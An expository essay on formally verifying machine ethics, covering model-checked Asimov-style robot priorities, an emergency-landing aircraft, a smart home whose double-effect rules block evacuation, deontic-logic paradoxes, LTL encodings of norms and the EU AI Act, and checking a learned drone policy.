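| Second | How close the robot gets to the place it was ordered to go |
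| Third | How far the robot stays from danger |

It compares two tasks on the first law. If they tie, it moves to the second law, and if they tie again, to the third. If they still tie, it chooses the task with the shorter walk or the longer wait for the human, depending on how close the danger is.

A model checker can't test every possible distance, since there are infinitely many. But for each law, the decision program uses only whether task 1 is better, task 2 is better or neither is. With three laws, that makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for two tasks. The first law settles 18 of them, the second settles 6 and the third settles 2. In the last one, the tasks tie under all three laws, and the extra rules decide. The checker went through all the combinations, along with the possible results of the tie-breaks and whether the human was close to danger.

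Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each law. If the robot chooses task 1, then task 2 would not have been better for the human. If it chooses task 1 although task 2 follows its orders better, then task 1 is better for the human. The property for the third law, with t₁ ≺ t₂ meaning that task 1 is better than task 2, is

□(chosen(t₁) ∧ t₂ ≺ᵣ t₁ → t₁ ≺ₕ t₂ ∨ t₁ ≺ₒ t₂),

where r stands for the robot's own safety, h for the human's safety and o for orders. In words, the robot puts itself in more danger than it needs to only when this protects the human or obeys an order. Each proof took less than a minute, over a model with 1,192 states.

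The formula above follows later slides by Dennis. The original paper swaps the symbols for the human's safety and the robot's, presumably by mistake. The swapped version describes what must hold when the robot has chosen the worse task for the human. The robot never does that, so the formula would pass a checker without testing the third law. A proof is only as informative as the formula φ it establishes, and this kind of error is easy to miss because the two versions look so similar.

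### Why the preferences must be transitive

All three properties have the form "if the robot chooses this task, then…", so a robot that never chose anything would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a fourth property, that the robot eventually chooses some task. When they tried to prove it for three tasks, the checker quickly found a counterexample.

The checker had been free to supply any answers to the comparisons, including circular ones in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1. In that case there is no best task, and the program picks nothing. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. With three tasks there are three pairs to compare, and so 27 possible sets of answers under each law. Eight of these are not transitive. Two are full circles, and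 in the other six, one task is better than a second and the second is better than a third, but the first and third tie.

It may seem obvious that distances can't behave like this, but a small change to the program would be enough to cause it. Suppose the robot treated two tasks as tied under the first law whenever they differed by less than 10 centimetres:

| Task | Human's distance from danger | How well it obeys the order |
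|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 m | Worst |
| B | 1.12 m | Middle |
| C | 1.04 m | Best |

A and B tie on the first law, so B wins on the second. B and C also tie on the first law, so C wins on the second. But A and C are 16 centimetres apart, which is enough for A to win on the first law. Each option therefore loses to another, and the robot stands still while the human walks towards the danger.

The actual program uses a fixed threshold instead. It treats all tasks that keep the human far enough from danger as tied, ranks them above the tasks that don't, and ranks those remaining tasks by distance. This ranking can't contain a circle. In a supplement to the paper, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof, which assumes that no two tasks have exactly the same distance.

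They then told the checker to consider only transitive preferences. All four properties now held for three tasks, over a model of about 1.7 million states, and each took about three days to prove. Without the restriction, they had given up on the three-task proofs of the laws after a week. The assumption made the fourth property true and the search short enough to finish, but the proof now depends on it, and it would have to hold in the real robot too.

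### An aircraft with nowhere good to land

None of these proofs addresses whether Asimov's laws are the right laws. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, came closer to that kind of question with the case of an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing.

The aircraft uses explicit ethics only as a fallback. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), its designers assumed that normal operation was already ethical. When something unexpected happens, a planner proposes courses of action and labels each with the principles it would violate. The agent then chooses between them using a ranked list of principles. For the landing, these are, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property.

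To compare two plans, the agent ignores the violations they share and chooses the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If these are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. In another of Dennis's examples, an aircraft on the ground can turn left, damaging itself and airport equipment, or carry straight on and risk hitting a crewed aircraft. It turns left because two minor violations are better than one grave one.

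For the emergency landing there were four possible plans:

| Plan | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Land in a field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Land on an empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Land in an empty field | None |

The researchers had the checker try the program with every combination of available plans, of which there are 15 if at least one plan is always available. Eight include the empty field, and in those the aircraft should land there. Six others include the road, the power lines or both, and the aircraft should use one of those. The last includes only the field with people in it. The checks confirmed that the aircraft used each plan only when no higher-ranked one was available. For example, it used the road only when there was no empty field.

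This result only slightly supports the ranking. No plan endangers an animal, and none lists damage to the aircraft, so the scenario can't show whether those two principles are in the right place. Four principles have 24 strict orders, and any of the 12 that rank harming people as worse than damaging property would have produced the same landings. The ranking also treats the road and the power lines as equally bad, because both violate only the property principle. Dennis and Fisher's description of the power-line field mentions possible damage to other aircraft on the ground, and some people would prefer the road for that reason. Verification would have detected this only if someone had written a formal property stating that the road is better.

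The researchers also proved that the agent, as implemented, always picks the least unethical plan available. They did this by replacing the four plans with anonymous ones and letting the checker assign them every possible set of violations. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, describes the aircraft work as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". The same proof would still hold if the policy ranked property above people.

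### The smart home that would not evacuate

A policy can also go wrong when each of its rules looks harmless. Dennis and Fisher's best example comes from a program they and their co-workers built to run a smart home. The program can apply several ethical theories, which often disagree. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a home just before Christmas that could switch on a video game. The game is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet, and the mother has presents to wrap. The utilitarian version switches on the game, because the mother will then watch her favourite television programme, which counts for more than the wrapping. The Kantian version, which may not use anyone merely as a means, switches it on and reminds her about the presents, so that the child benefits too. A third version, which follows the principle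 of double effect, leaves the game off. Engineers could prove that each version implements its theory correctly.

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and concerns acts with both good and bad effects. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, knowing that it may shorten her life. Many people think this is permissible, but that killing her to end the pain is not. The difference lies in what the doctor intends and in whether the harm is the means to the benefit. In the program, an option has to meet five conditions:

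1. The action itself has a utility of zero or more.
2. No intended consequence has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Now there is a fire in the house, and it is dark. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its model of cause and effect is short:

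- If the home turns on the lights, the lights are on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

Dennis and Fisher assign a utility of 10 to people being safe, −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and 0 to everything else. In the model, the intended consequence of attempting an evacuation is that people leave, and the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that they are on.

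The principle of double effect forbids the home from doing both, even though that is clearly the right choice and has the highest total available, 10 − 1 = 9. Dennis and Fisher trace the problem to the fourth condition. The program counts one thing as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people couldn't see, so they wouldn't leave and wouldn't be safe. The program therefore treats having the lights on as a negative consequence that is a means to a positive one.

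Applying all the conditions to the published model turns up more failures:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes (9) |
| Lights only | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails (−1) |
| Evacuation only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails (0) |
| Neither | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails (0) |

Turning on the lights and evacuating also breaks the second condition, because having the lights on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. It breaks the third because people leaving is intended but has a utility of zero, while their safety is not listed as an intended consequence. The principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, yet a home that acts only on permitted options will end up doing nothing.

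Some of this may be due to the published model, which Dennis and Fisher say is simplified. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, the paper by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues that introduced the program, reports that users found it hard to list the intended consequences of each action. The program therefore works them out from a list of general goals, which in that paper's example includes safety. If safety counts as intended, the third condition holds, but the second and fourth still fail.

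The researchers who built the program could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on and assigning the −1 to it. People would be just as safe if the lights used no power, so electricity use would no longer be a means to safety, and the home wouldn't intend it either. With safety listed as an intended consequence, all five conditions would hold.

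This repair is reasonable but fragile. In the fuller version of the model in Dennis's slides, leaving the house also has a utility of −1, perhaps because going out into the street is a nuisance. People become safe by leaving, so the fourth condition would fail again, and someone would have to move that negative utility too. The home's decision depends on whether the programmer attaches a small negative utility to an event or to something that follows from it, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether to leave people in a burning house.

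The program followed its theory without error here, and an implementation property would have confirmed this. A scenario property can catch the fault. Dennis and Fisher describe trying to verify one, that in a fire the home always chooses to evacuate, whatever else is true in the background. The background conditions matter because, if safety counts as intended, the published model does evacuate during the day, when nobody needs the lights, so a single test with a fire at noon would have passed.

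### Is approval enough?

Some designers of ethical machines would answer that people should decide these matters before anyone builds the system. The developers would ask its stakeholders (the people who will use it or be affected by it) for their values and priorities, write these down, and have the stakeholders approve the result. If the program then applies what they approved, it is "correct by construction" and there is nothing left to verify. Supporters of systems built from stated principles claim this as one of their advantages, since nobody could approve the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

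Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample. Its model fits on half a page and looks like common sense. Each line could be translated into plain English, and a resident who read that people can see if the lights are on, or that electricity has a small cost, would have no reason to object. The fault appears only when the lines are combined with the fourth condition. The researchers who wrote the program missed it, and people without training in logic probably would too.

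The argument is convincing because it holds even when the stakeholders are careful and agree with each other. Somebody can sincerely approve every rule in a list without approving everything that follows from them, since nobody works out all the consequences of what they accept. Dennis and Fisher agree that more thorough questioning by the developers might help, but don't think it is always possible. Some systems may also learn their users' values while running, so the list approved at the start is no longer the one in use. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any user preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

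Approval also works better when people can see how the system will behave as well as the rules it follows. Few residents could find the fault in a list of causal rules and utilities, but any of them could reject the sentence "if there is a fire at night, the home will not evacuate you". A model checker can produce statements like this, but only about situations that someone has thought to check.

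### Every case in the model

When a checker establishes M ⊨ φ, no run of M violates φ. Testing can't give this assurance, because a system that passes 30,000 test cases can still fail in a rare case. The proof also doesn't require guessing how often each situation will come up. For the Asimov robot, the 27 combinations represent every pair of tasks at any distances, including pairs that no tester would set up. This assurance extends to the real robot only as far as the model matches it.

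The number of preference combinations to check rises steeply with the number of tasks. Under the three laws, two tasks give 27 combinations, three give 19,683 and four give about 387 million. These counts exclude the tie-breaks and do not assume transitivity. Bremner and colleagues considered three tasks enough for their robot because its planner adds three when the human is in danger. In their trials, though, the robot compared those three with two it already had, making five tasks and about 206 trillion combinations.

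A faster computer would not make a search of that size practical, but a short argument by hand can replace it. If the preferences never form a cycle and the tie-breaks can always choose between two tasks, then any finite set of tasks, however large, has a best one.

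## Stating norms so that a proof can check them

The properties that researchers proved for the Asimov robot and the aircraft were ordinary requirements. A program that fails to meet one has a fault that somebody should fix. Many rules people want a machine to follow are harder to write as φ.

Suppose a norm forbids the home-care robot from telling the patient's family about her health. If the robot tells the daughter about a missed dose, it breaks the norm, but the norm still applies and the situation involves no contradiction. The norm has exceptions, such as the patient's consent, and it can conflict with other norms, such as one that requires the robot to ring a relative if the patient is unconscious. Another norm may require the robot to admit to the patient that it told the daughter without permission. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that applies once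 somebody has violated another one.

Even a well-built robot may break a norm, for example because it misheard the patient and thought she consented. Its norms should therefore include contrary-to-duty obligations, which state what it must do after a violation. Normative compliance, which is acting in accordance with a stated set of norms, includes meeting these obligations.

### Chisholm's paradox

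Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace it as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The most studied version, standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. *p* is forbidden if O¬*p* is true and permitted if O¬*p* is false. O*p* can be pictured as true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which everything is as it ought to be.

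Two principles of this logic cause the trouble:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *q* holds whenever *p* does, and *p* ought to hold, then *q* ought to hold.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four sentences seem perfectly consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them", the most literal translation leads to a contradiction:

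| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | He ought to go |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them |
| 4 | ¬*g* | He doesn't go |
| 5 | O*g* → O*t* | Line 2 and K |
| 6 | O*t* | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬*t* | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬*t* | Line 6 and D |

Lines 7 and 8 can't both be true. Dropping D would remove the formal contradiction, but the man would still have a duty to tell and a duty not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that in logics of this family, a single pair of opposite duties makes everything obligatory. If he ought to tell and ought not to tell, he ought to do both at once. That is impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, so he also ought to set fire to his neighbours' house.

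The translation looks uneven because O applies to the whole "if" statement in line 2 but only to its second part in line 3. Making the lines match would make one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1. He goes in every ideal world, so any statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there, however it ends. If line 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

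Software can detect both faults. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated a similar puzzle about a thief into input for the theorem prover Hyper and used it to show that the uneven version is inconsistent. To test whether a norm is redundant, they replace it with its negation and use Hyper to check for a contradiction. This would be useful for checking a long list of norms, but somebody still has to find a better translation.

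The contradiction arises because the derivation produces duties in two ways. Line 6 derives one duty from another, since a man who ought to go also ought to do what is required of him if he goes. Line 7 derives a duty from the fact that he isn't going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* calls the first deontic detachment and the second factual detachment, and explains why nobody can accept both without restriction.

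Without factual detachment, the rule for people who stay at home never implies that anyone who stays at home has a duty. But keeping factual detachment also causes a problem. Suppose Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. If he does kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently is a way of killing her, so standard deontic logic then implies that he ought to kill her.

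Some logicians separate the duties by time, so that the man ought to tell his neighbours until it is too late for him to go. This doesn't help with a housing estate that has dogs but ought not to, and that ought to have warning signs if it has dogs and no signs if it doesn't. José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations. The man has an ideal obligation to go and say so, but an actual obligation to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide what he does.

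### A privacy act in temporal logic

Most of the powerful model checkers work with temporal logics such as LTL, so engineers have a practical reason to state norms in LTL. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that it may be unsuitable for this. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
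2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Let C mean that there is a court order, A that the organisation collects personal information, B that it destroys this information unread, and D that it collects medical information. The act then sorts situations as follows:

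| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| C | Compliant |
| No C, no A, no D | Compliant |
| No C, but A and B | Weakly compliant, because B makes up for A |
| No C, A without B | Not compliant |
| No C, but D | Not compliant, whatever else happens |

The last row applies even if the organisation destroys the personal information. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so Section 3 still forbids it from collecting medical information.

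Governatori first tries writing the prohibition of A as □¬A, "A never happens". A violation would then be □¬A ∧ A. This formula is never true, because □ ("always") includes the present moment, so no violation could trigger the duty to destroy the information. Unlike an ordinary requirement, the prohibition can't be stated as something that always holds, because it must still apply when it is broken.

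He therefore adds an operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a run if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. In ordinary LTL this is □φ ∨ ◇(¬φ ∧ ◇ψ). His translation of the act is:

| | Formula | Norm it is meant to express |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for it |
| N2 | C → ◇A | With an order, A is permitted |
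| N3 | □¬A → □¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D |
| N4 | ◇A → ◇D | If A is permitted, so is D |

An organisation that never has a court order could collect both personal and medical information at time *t*₁, then destroy the personal information unread at *t*₂. N1 is true because B follows A, and N2 is true because there is no order. At *t*₁, N3 is true because the organisation collects personal information, which makes the "if" part false, and N4 is true because it also collects medical information. The run therefore satisfies the formulas, although the act makes the medical collection illegal. Governatori put the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, who all agreed that it was illegal.

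### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, agree that this run breaks the act, but they blame the translation rather than LTL. N2 and N4 wrongly equate "permitted" with "will happen at some time", and N3 stops applying as soon as the organisation collects any personal information, legally or not.

They sort the runs directly, with one formula for each class:

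- **Fully compliant:** □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is an order or the organisation collects nothing.
- **Weakly compliant:** ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □(¬C ∧ A → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D). There is at least one illegal collection of personal information, destruction follows every such collection, and the organisation never collects medical information without an order.
- **Violating:** ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))). At some moment without an order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

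Every run falls into exactly one class. Governatori's run is violating because of the medical information at *t*₁. Two more runs show that his formulas are too strict as well as too lenient:

| Run | N1–N4 | Alechina and colleagues' formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No order. Collects both kinds of information, destroys the personal information | Accepted | Violating |
| No order. Collects only personal information, destroys it | Rejected by N4 | Weakly compliant |
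| Has an order throughout, collects nothing | Rejected by N2 | Fully compliant |

The right-hand column matches the act each time. On Governatori's translation, an organisation that has illegally collected personal information can satisfy N4 only by collecting medical information too. He notes in a footnote that N3 and N4 together make "A happens at some time" equivalent to "D happens at some time", and calls this harmless for his purpose. I agree that the equivalence is harmless for showing that one translation fails, but it makes the example much weaker as evidence against LTL.

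Whether a formula is true also depends on where in a run it is checked. Suppose an organisation illegally collects information on Monday, destroys it on Tuesday, then collects more on Wednesday and keeps it. N1 is true if it is checked only on Monday, because destruction followed one of the two collections. Governatori checks his formulas at every state, which exposes the violation on Wednesday. A model checker normally evaluates a formula at the start of a run, so an engineer would have to put □ in front of N1.

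### What remains in dispute

Governatori anticipated part of the reply. He concedes that someone could list the lawful runs and then derive formulas that describe them, but he calls this "useless" because people must first work out which norms apply and which runs break them. If they derive the formulas from the system under test, the system is also bound to pass.

That last objection doesn't apply to the three formulas above, because they come from the act. An engineer could learn something by checking any organisation's procedures against them. But he is right that people have to do the reasoning. The formula □(¬C → ¬D) doesn't show that the ban on D depends on whether A is permitted. Alechina and colleagues translated the finished classification into LTL. If parliament amended the act to permit collecting personal information with the person's consent, a lawyer would add one rule, and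 permission to collect medical information would follow from Section 3. In LTL, somebody would have to notice this consequence and change all three formulas.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no LTL formula can stand for an obligation in the way O*p* does. Suppose a formula X were true of exactly the runs that comply with some obligation, and take one of those runs. The negation ¬X should then stand for "this is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with it too, and ¬X must also be true of that run. Since X and ¬X can't both be true, there is no such formula. LTL can still describe the runs that don't violate an obligation. For "*p* is obligatory when *q*", the description is □(*q* → *p*).

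This works less well for contrary-to-duty obligations. If a formula requires full compliance with "don't kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", the second norm makes no difference, because no accepted run contains a killing. If it requires only weak compliance, the first norm makes no difference, and killing gently is acceptable. Weak compliance suits the privacy act because destroying the information legally excuses collecting it, whereas killing gently doesn't excuse the killing.

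Neufeld and colleagues show this effect in a small game. A merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack, it should negotiate by giving them its goods. The formula for full compliance keeps the merchant at home, because it can't reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. Under the formula for weak compliance, the merchant's most profitable route crosses both dangerous areas, even though it could have avoided one.

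### Specifying violations and exceptions

A later compromise is to leave obligations themselves out of LTL and describe only how an agent would break them. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) calls these descriptions violation specifications. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 defined obligation using a special statement meaning "a violation has occurred". For permissions that override an obligation, exception specifications describe when the agent is exempt from it.

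The formulas use the LTL operator U, "until". The formula φ U ψ is true if ψ happens at some point and φ holds at every moment before that. Applied to the home-care robot, they look like this:

| Norm | Example | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate obligation | When the patient falls, call for help | Violation: ◇(falls ∧ ¬calls) |
| Maintained obligation | Once she asks for privacy, keep the camera off until she ends the request | Violation: ◇(asks ∧ (¬ends U camera_on)) |
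| Deadline obligation | After two missed doses, alert the nurse before the next dose is due | Violation: ◇(two_missed ∧ (¬alert U next_dose)) |
| Permission as an exception | The camera must be off while she is undressed, but may be on if she has fallen | Exception: ◇(camera_on ∧ undressed ∧ fallen) |

The deadline formula improves on the property □(two_missed → ◇alert), which a robot could satisfy by alerting the nurse ten years later. Nobody could prove from the robot's records that it had broken that property, since the alert might still come. With a deadline, the records show a violation as soon as the next dose is due and no alert has been sent. The formulas also settle cases that an engineer may not have considered. For example, if the robot switches on its camera at the same step that the patient ends her request, it violates the formula for the maintained obligation.

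Keeping a separate specification for each norm also resolves the problem of the gentle murder. Any killing violates "don't kill", and a brutal killing also violates "if you kill, kill gently". Someone who doesn't kill has no violations, a gentle murderer has one and a brutal murderer has two, which is the right order. Neufeld and colleagues train learning agents with a penalty for each violation. The engineer still has to work out every condition and exception before writing the formulas, so Governatori's objection about who does the reasoning remains unanswered.

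### Rules that override other rules

Defeasible deontic logic can do that reasoning. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain its parts in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater blocks a conclusion without supporting the opposite one, so it is a natural way to write a permission. A superiority relation states which rule wins when two conflict.

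The home-care robot might have these three rules:

- R1 (defeasible): if the patient has asked for privacy, the robot ought not to ring her daughter.
- R2 (defeasible): if the patient is unconscious, the robot ought to ring her daughter. R2 overrides R1.
- R3 (defeater): if the patient consents, R1 doesn't make ringing forbidden.

A proof in this logic resembles an argument. A proof that the robot ought to ring starts with a rule that has that conclusion and whose condition is true. Every rule that supports the opposite or blocks the conclusion must either not apply or lose to a stronger rule that applies.

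If a patient who asked for privacy is now unconscious, R2 requires ringing and R1 forbids it, but R2 overrides R1, so the robot must ring. Without that stated priority, neither duty would follow. This is much better than the explosion of duties in standard deontic logic, though it leaves the robot with no guidance in an emergency. If the patient is awake and consents, R3 blocks R1, so the robot may ring but doesn't have to.

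The privacy act also gets the correct result when each prohibition is written as a defeasible rule and each permission as a defeater. At *t*₁ there is no court order, so nothing blocks the ban on collecting personal information. Because that collection is not permitted, nothing blocks the ban on collecting medical information either. Destroying the personal information at *t*₂ fulfils the duty that arose from the breach, and no rule turns this into a permission.

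An engineer can combine defeasible deontic logic with LTL. In the merchant study, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe a program that goes through every combination of basic facts, uses a theorem prover to work out the duties in each, and writes an LTL formula that excludes the combinations in which a duty goes unfulfilled. The prover is fast, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra fact, so twenty facts give more than a million.

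The resulting formula can also forbid too much. One set of rules limits how much wood the merchant may take. The program has to describe actions by how they change the situation, so it describes cutting down a tree as moving from a state with a tree to a state with wood. A merchant that already carries wood and walks from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood is lying makes the same change, so the formula forbids the walk.

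### What the logic leaves to judgement

Both approaches need definite facts and a decision about which norm takes priority when two conflict. Suppose the robot must take "reasonable care" of its patient. A programmer could define this as checking on her every two hours. A prover can then establish that the robot never goes longer without checking, but the proof would still hold if the robot left her on the floor for an hour and 59 minutes. Fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, would avoid the sudden cut-off, but someone would still have to decide what makes care reasonable to degree 0.7 and whether 0.7 is enough.

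Priorities are also hard to set. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler warn that under a strict ranking, when there is always some risk of breaking the most important norm, an agent may ignore every other norm to reduce that risk slightly. If preventing falls strictly outranked respecting the patient's wishes, the robot would oppose every walk to the garden. The researchers prefer a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one, but somebody then has to decide how large the improvement must be.

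Translating real law into logic raises all these problems at once. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) searched the European Union's 2024 law on AI for the kinds of statement that a logic would have to express. Besides obligations, prohibitions and permissions, Lawniczak found contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that fall on particular parties, beliefs, time limits, exceptions and vague terms. For example, the Act restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places unless it is "strictly necessary" for certain purposes.

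Lawniczak encoded parts of the Act in Carmo and Jones's logic using a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs. One test was whether a company whose AI system breaks the rules has a duty to kill everyone. In standard deontic logic, this duty would have followed from a contradiction like Chisholm's. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the software found a counterexample, showing that it does not follow. The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vague terms, which cause much of the difficulty.

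Even simple prohibitions can change meaning when translated into logic. The published encoding of Article 5 bans social scoring only by or on behalf of public authorities. The text of the Act printed beside it has no such limit. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did, so the encoding probably follows that earlier draft. The difference hardly matters in an experiment about whether a logic works, but in a real compliance check, a proof could correctly show that a private company's scoring system satisfies the encoded rule even though the system is illegal under the Act.

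Article 20 is harder, because careful readers could disagree about its meaning. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take corrective action immediately if they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules. Lawniczak's encoding makes this duty depend on whether the system actually complies, although the same paper observes that the duty depends on the provider's belief. A provider whose system has a fault that nobody could have suspected would violate the encoded duty but not the one in the Act.

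Restoring the belief still leaves a choice. Suppose a customer's email arrives on Monday with test results showing that a system breaks the rules, but nobody at the company opens it until Thursday, when corrective action starts. Let each state be one day and "immediately" mean "on the same day".

| Meaning of "have reason to consider" | Violation specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company has received the evidence | ◇(received ∧ ¬corrects) | Violated on Monday |
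| Someone at the company has seen the evidence | ◇(read ∧ ¬corrects) | Not violated |

A regulator could defend the reading based on receipt by arguing that companies would otherwise benefit from not opening their post. The company could answer that nobody can act immediately on a message they haven't seen. Both formulas are consistent, and a model checker could easily handle either. Governatori writes of his own privacy act that agreement among a few lawyers isn't a true validation, and that only a court or another body with authority to interpret the law could provide one. An engineer who needs a formula for Article 20 before a court has ruled must pick one reading, and the proof will hold only for that reading.

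## From the verified model to the deployed system

Suppose a court has ruled on Article 20, the engineer has the right formula, and a model checker establishes M ⊨ φ. This result is about the model. It carries over to the machine the company sells only if three assumptions hold: the model includes the situations the machine will meet, the machine's sensors label those situations correctly, and the program it runs behaves as the model does.

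The home-care robot could fail on any of these points. Its model lets the patient either take a tablet or miss one. If she takes it and spits it out, the model has no state for this, and the robot records a dose. The program can also differ from the model. The checker found that the counter reset at midnight only because somebody had included the reset in the model. An engineer who built the model from the design document might have left it out, and the proof would have succeeded while the real robot still reset the counter. Running the checker on the decision program itself closes most of the gap between program and model.

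Labels are harder, because norms use words like "privacy" that no sensor measures. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a rule against violating patient privacy. Opening file X breaks this rule only if another rule states that doing so counts as violating privacy. If a private file has no such rule, a theorem prover will find no violation when the robot opens it.

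### A proved rule and a missed person

Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot stops whenever its detector reports a person ahead:

□(detected → stops)

The detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and the robot meets 1,000 people a day, so it misses one person a day on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The robot still obeys the proved rule every time, because the rule requires nothing when the detector reports nobody.

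The rule people want is □(person → stops). It follows from the proved rule only if □(person → detected) is also true, which it isn't, because the detector misses some people. The proof is still useful because it establishes that the robot fails to stop for a person only when the detector misses one, so engineers can concentrate on measuring the detector. For one expected miss a year, they would need a miss rate of 1 in 365,000. Supporting that rate would take about 1.1 million encounters without a miss, by the 3/*n* rule for perfect test results.

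Having the detector examine more images of each person helps less than it would if its errors were independent. With independent errors, it would miss a person in all ten of ten images about once in 10³⁰ encounters. But a person it misses because of a dark coat in a dark corridor is wearing the coat in every image, so it is likely to miss them repeatedly. Engineers can also make the detector more sensitive, but then the robot will also stop for coats on hooks.

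### Checking a learned policy

Many systems learn how to act. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing an action in each state) to collect as much reward as possible. Because the policy is learned, engineers can't read through it for faults as they would with a list of written rules. A model checker can still examine it if they have a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

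Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the example of a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the reward favours the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The program finds the policy that collects the most reward, deletes every action outside it, and uses a model checker to calculate the probability of avoiding the playground.

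The policy with the highest expected reward has a near-zero probability of avoiding the playground. A second algorithm then changes the policy in small steps, towards safety when that probability is below 0.75 and towards reward when it is above. This reduced the expected reward from 142 to almost 120. Another version, which averaged the two aims at every step, became almost certain to avoid the playground, with an expected reward slightly below 110. No policy could raise the probability of avoiding it above 0.998, because the wind can always carry the drone the wrong way.

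"Ought" has an unusual meaning in this logic. An agent ought to do whatever its best strategy guarantees, and the reward determines which strategy is best. By that definition, the original drone had no obligation to avoid the playground. The check can therefore show whether the reward produces the obligations the designers intended, but not whether they intended the right ones.

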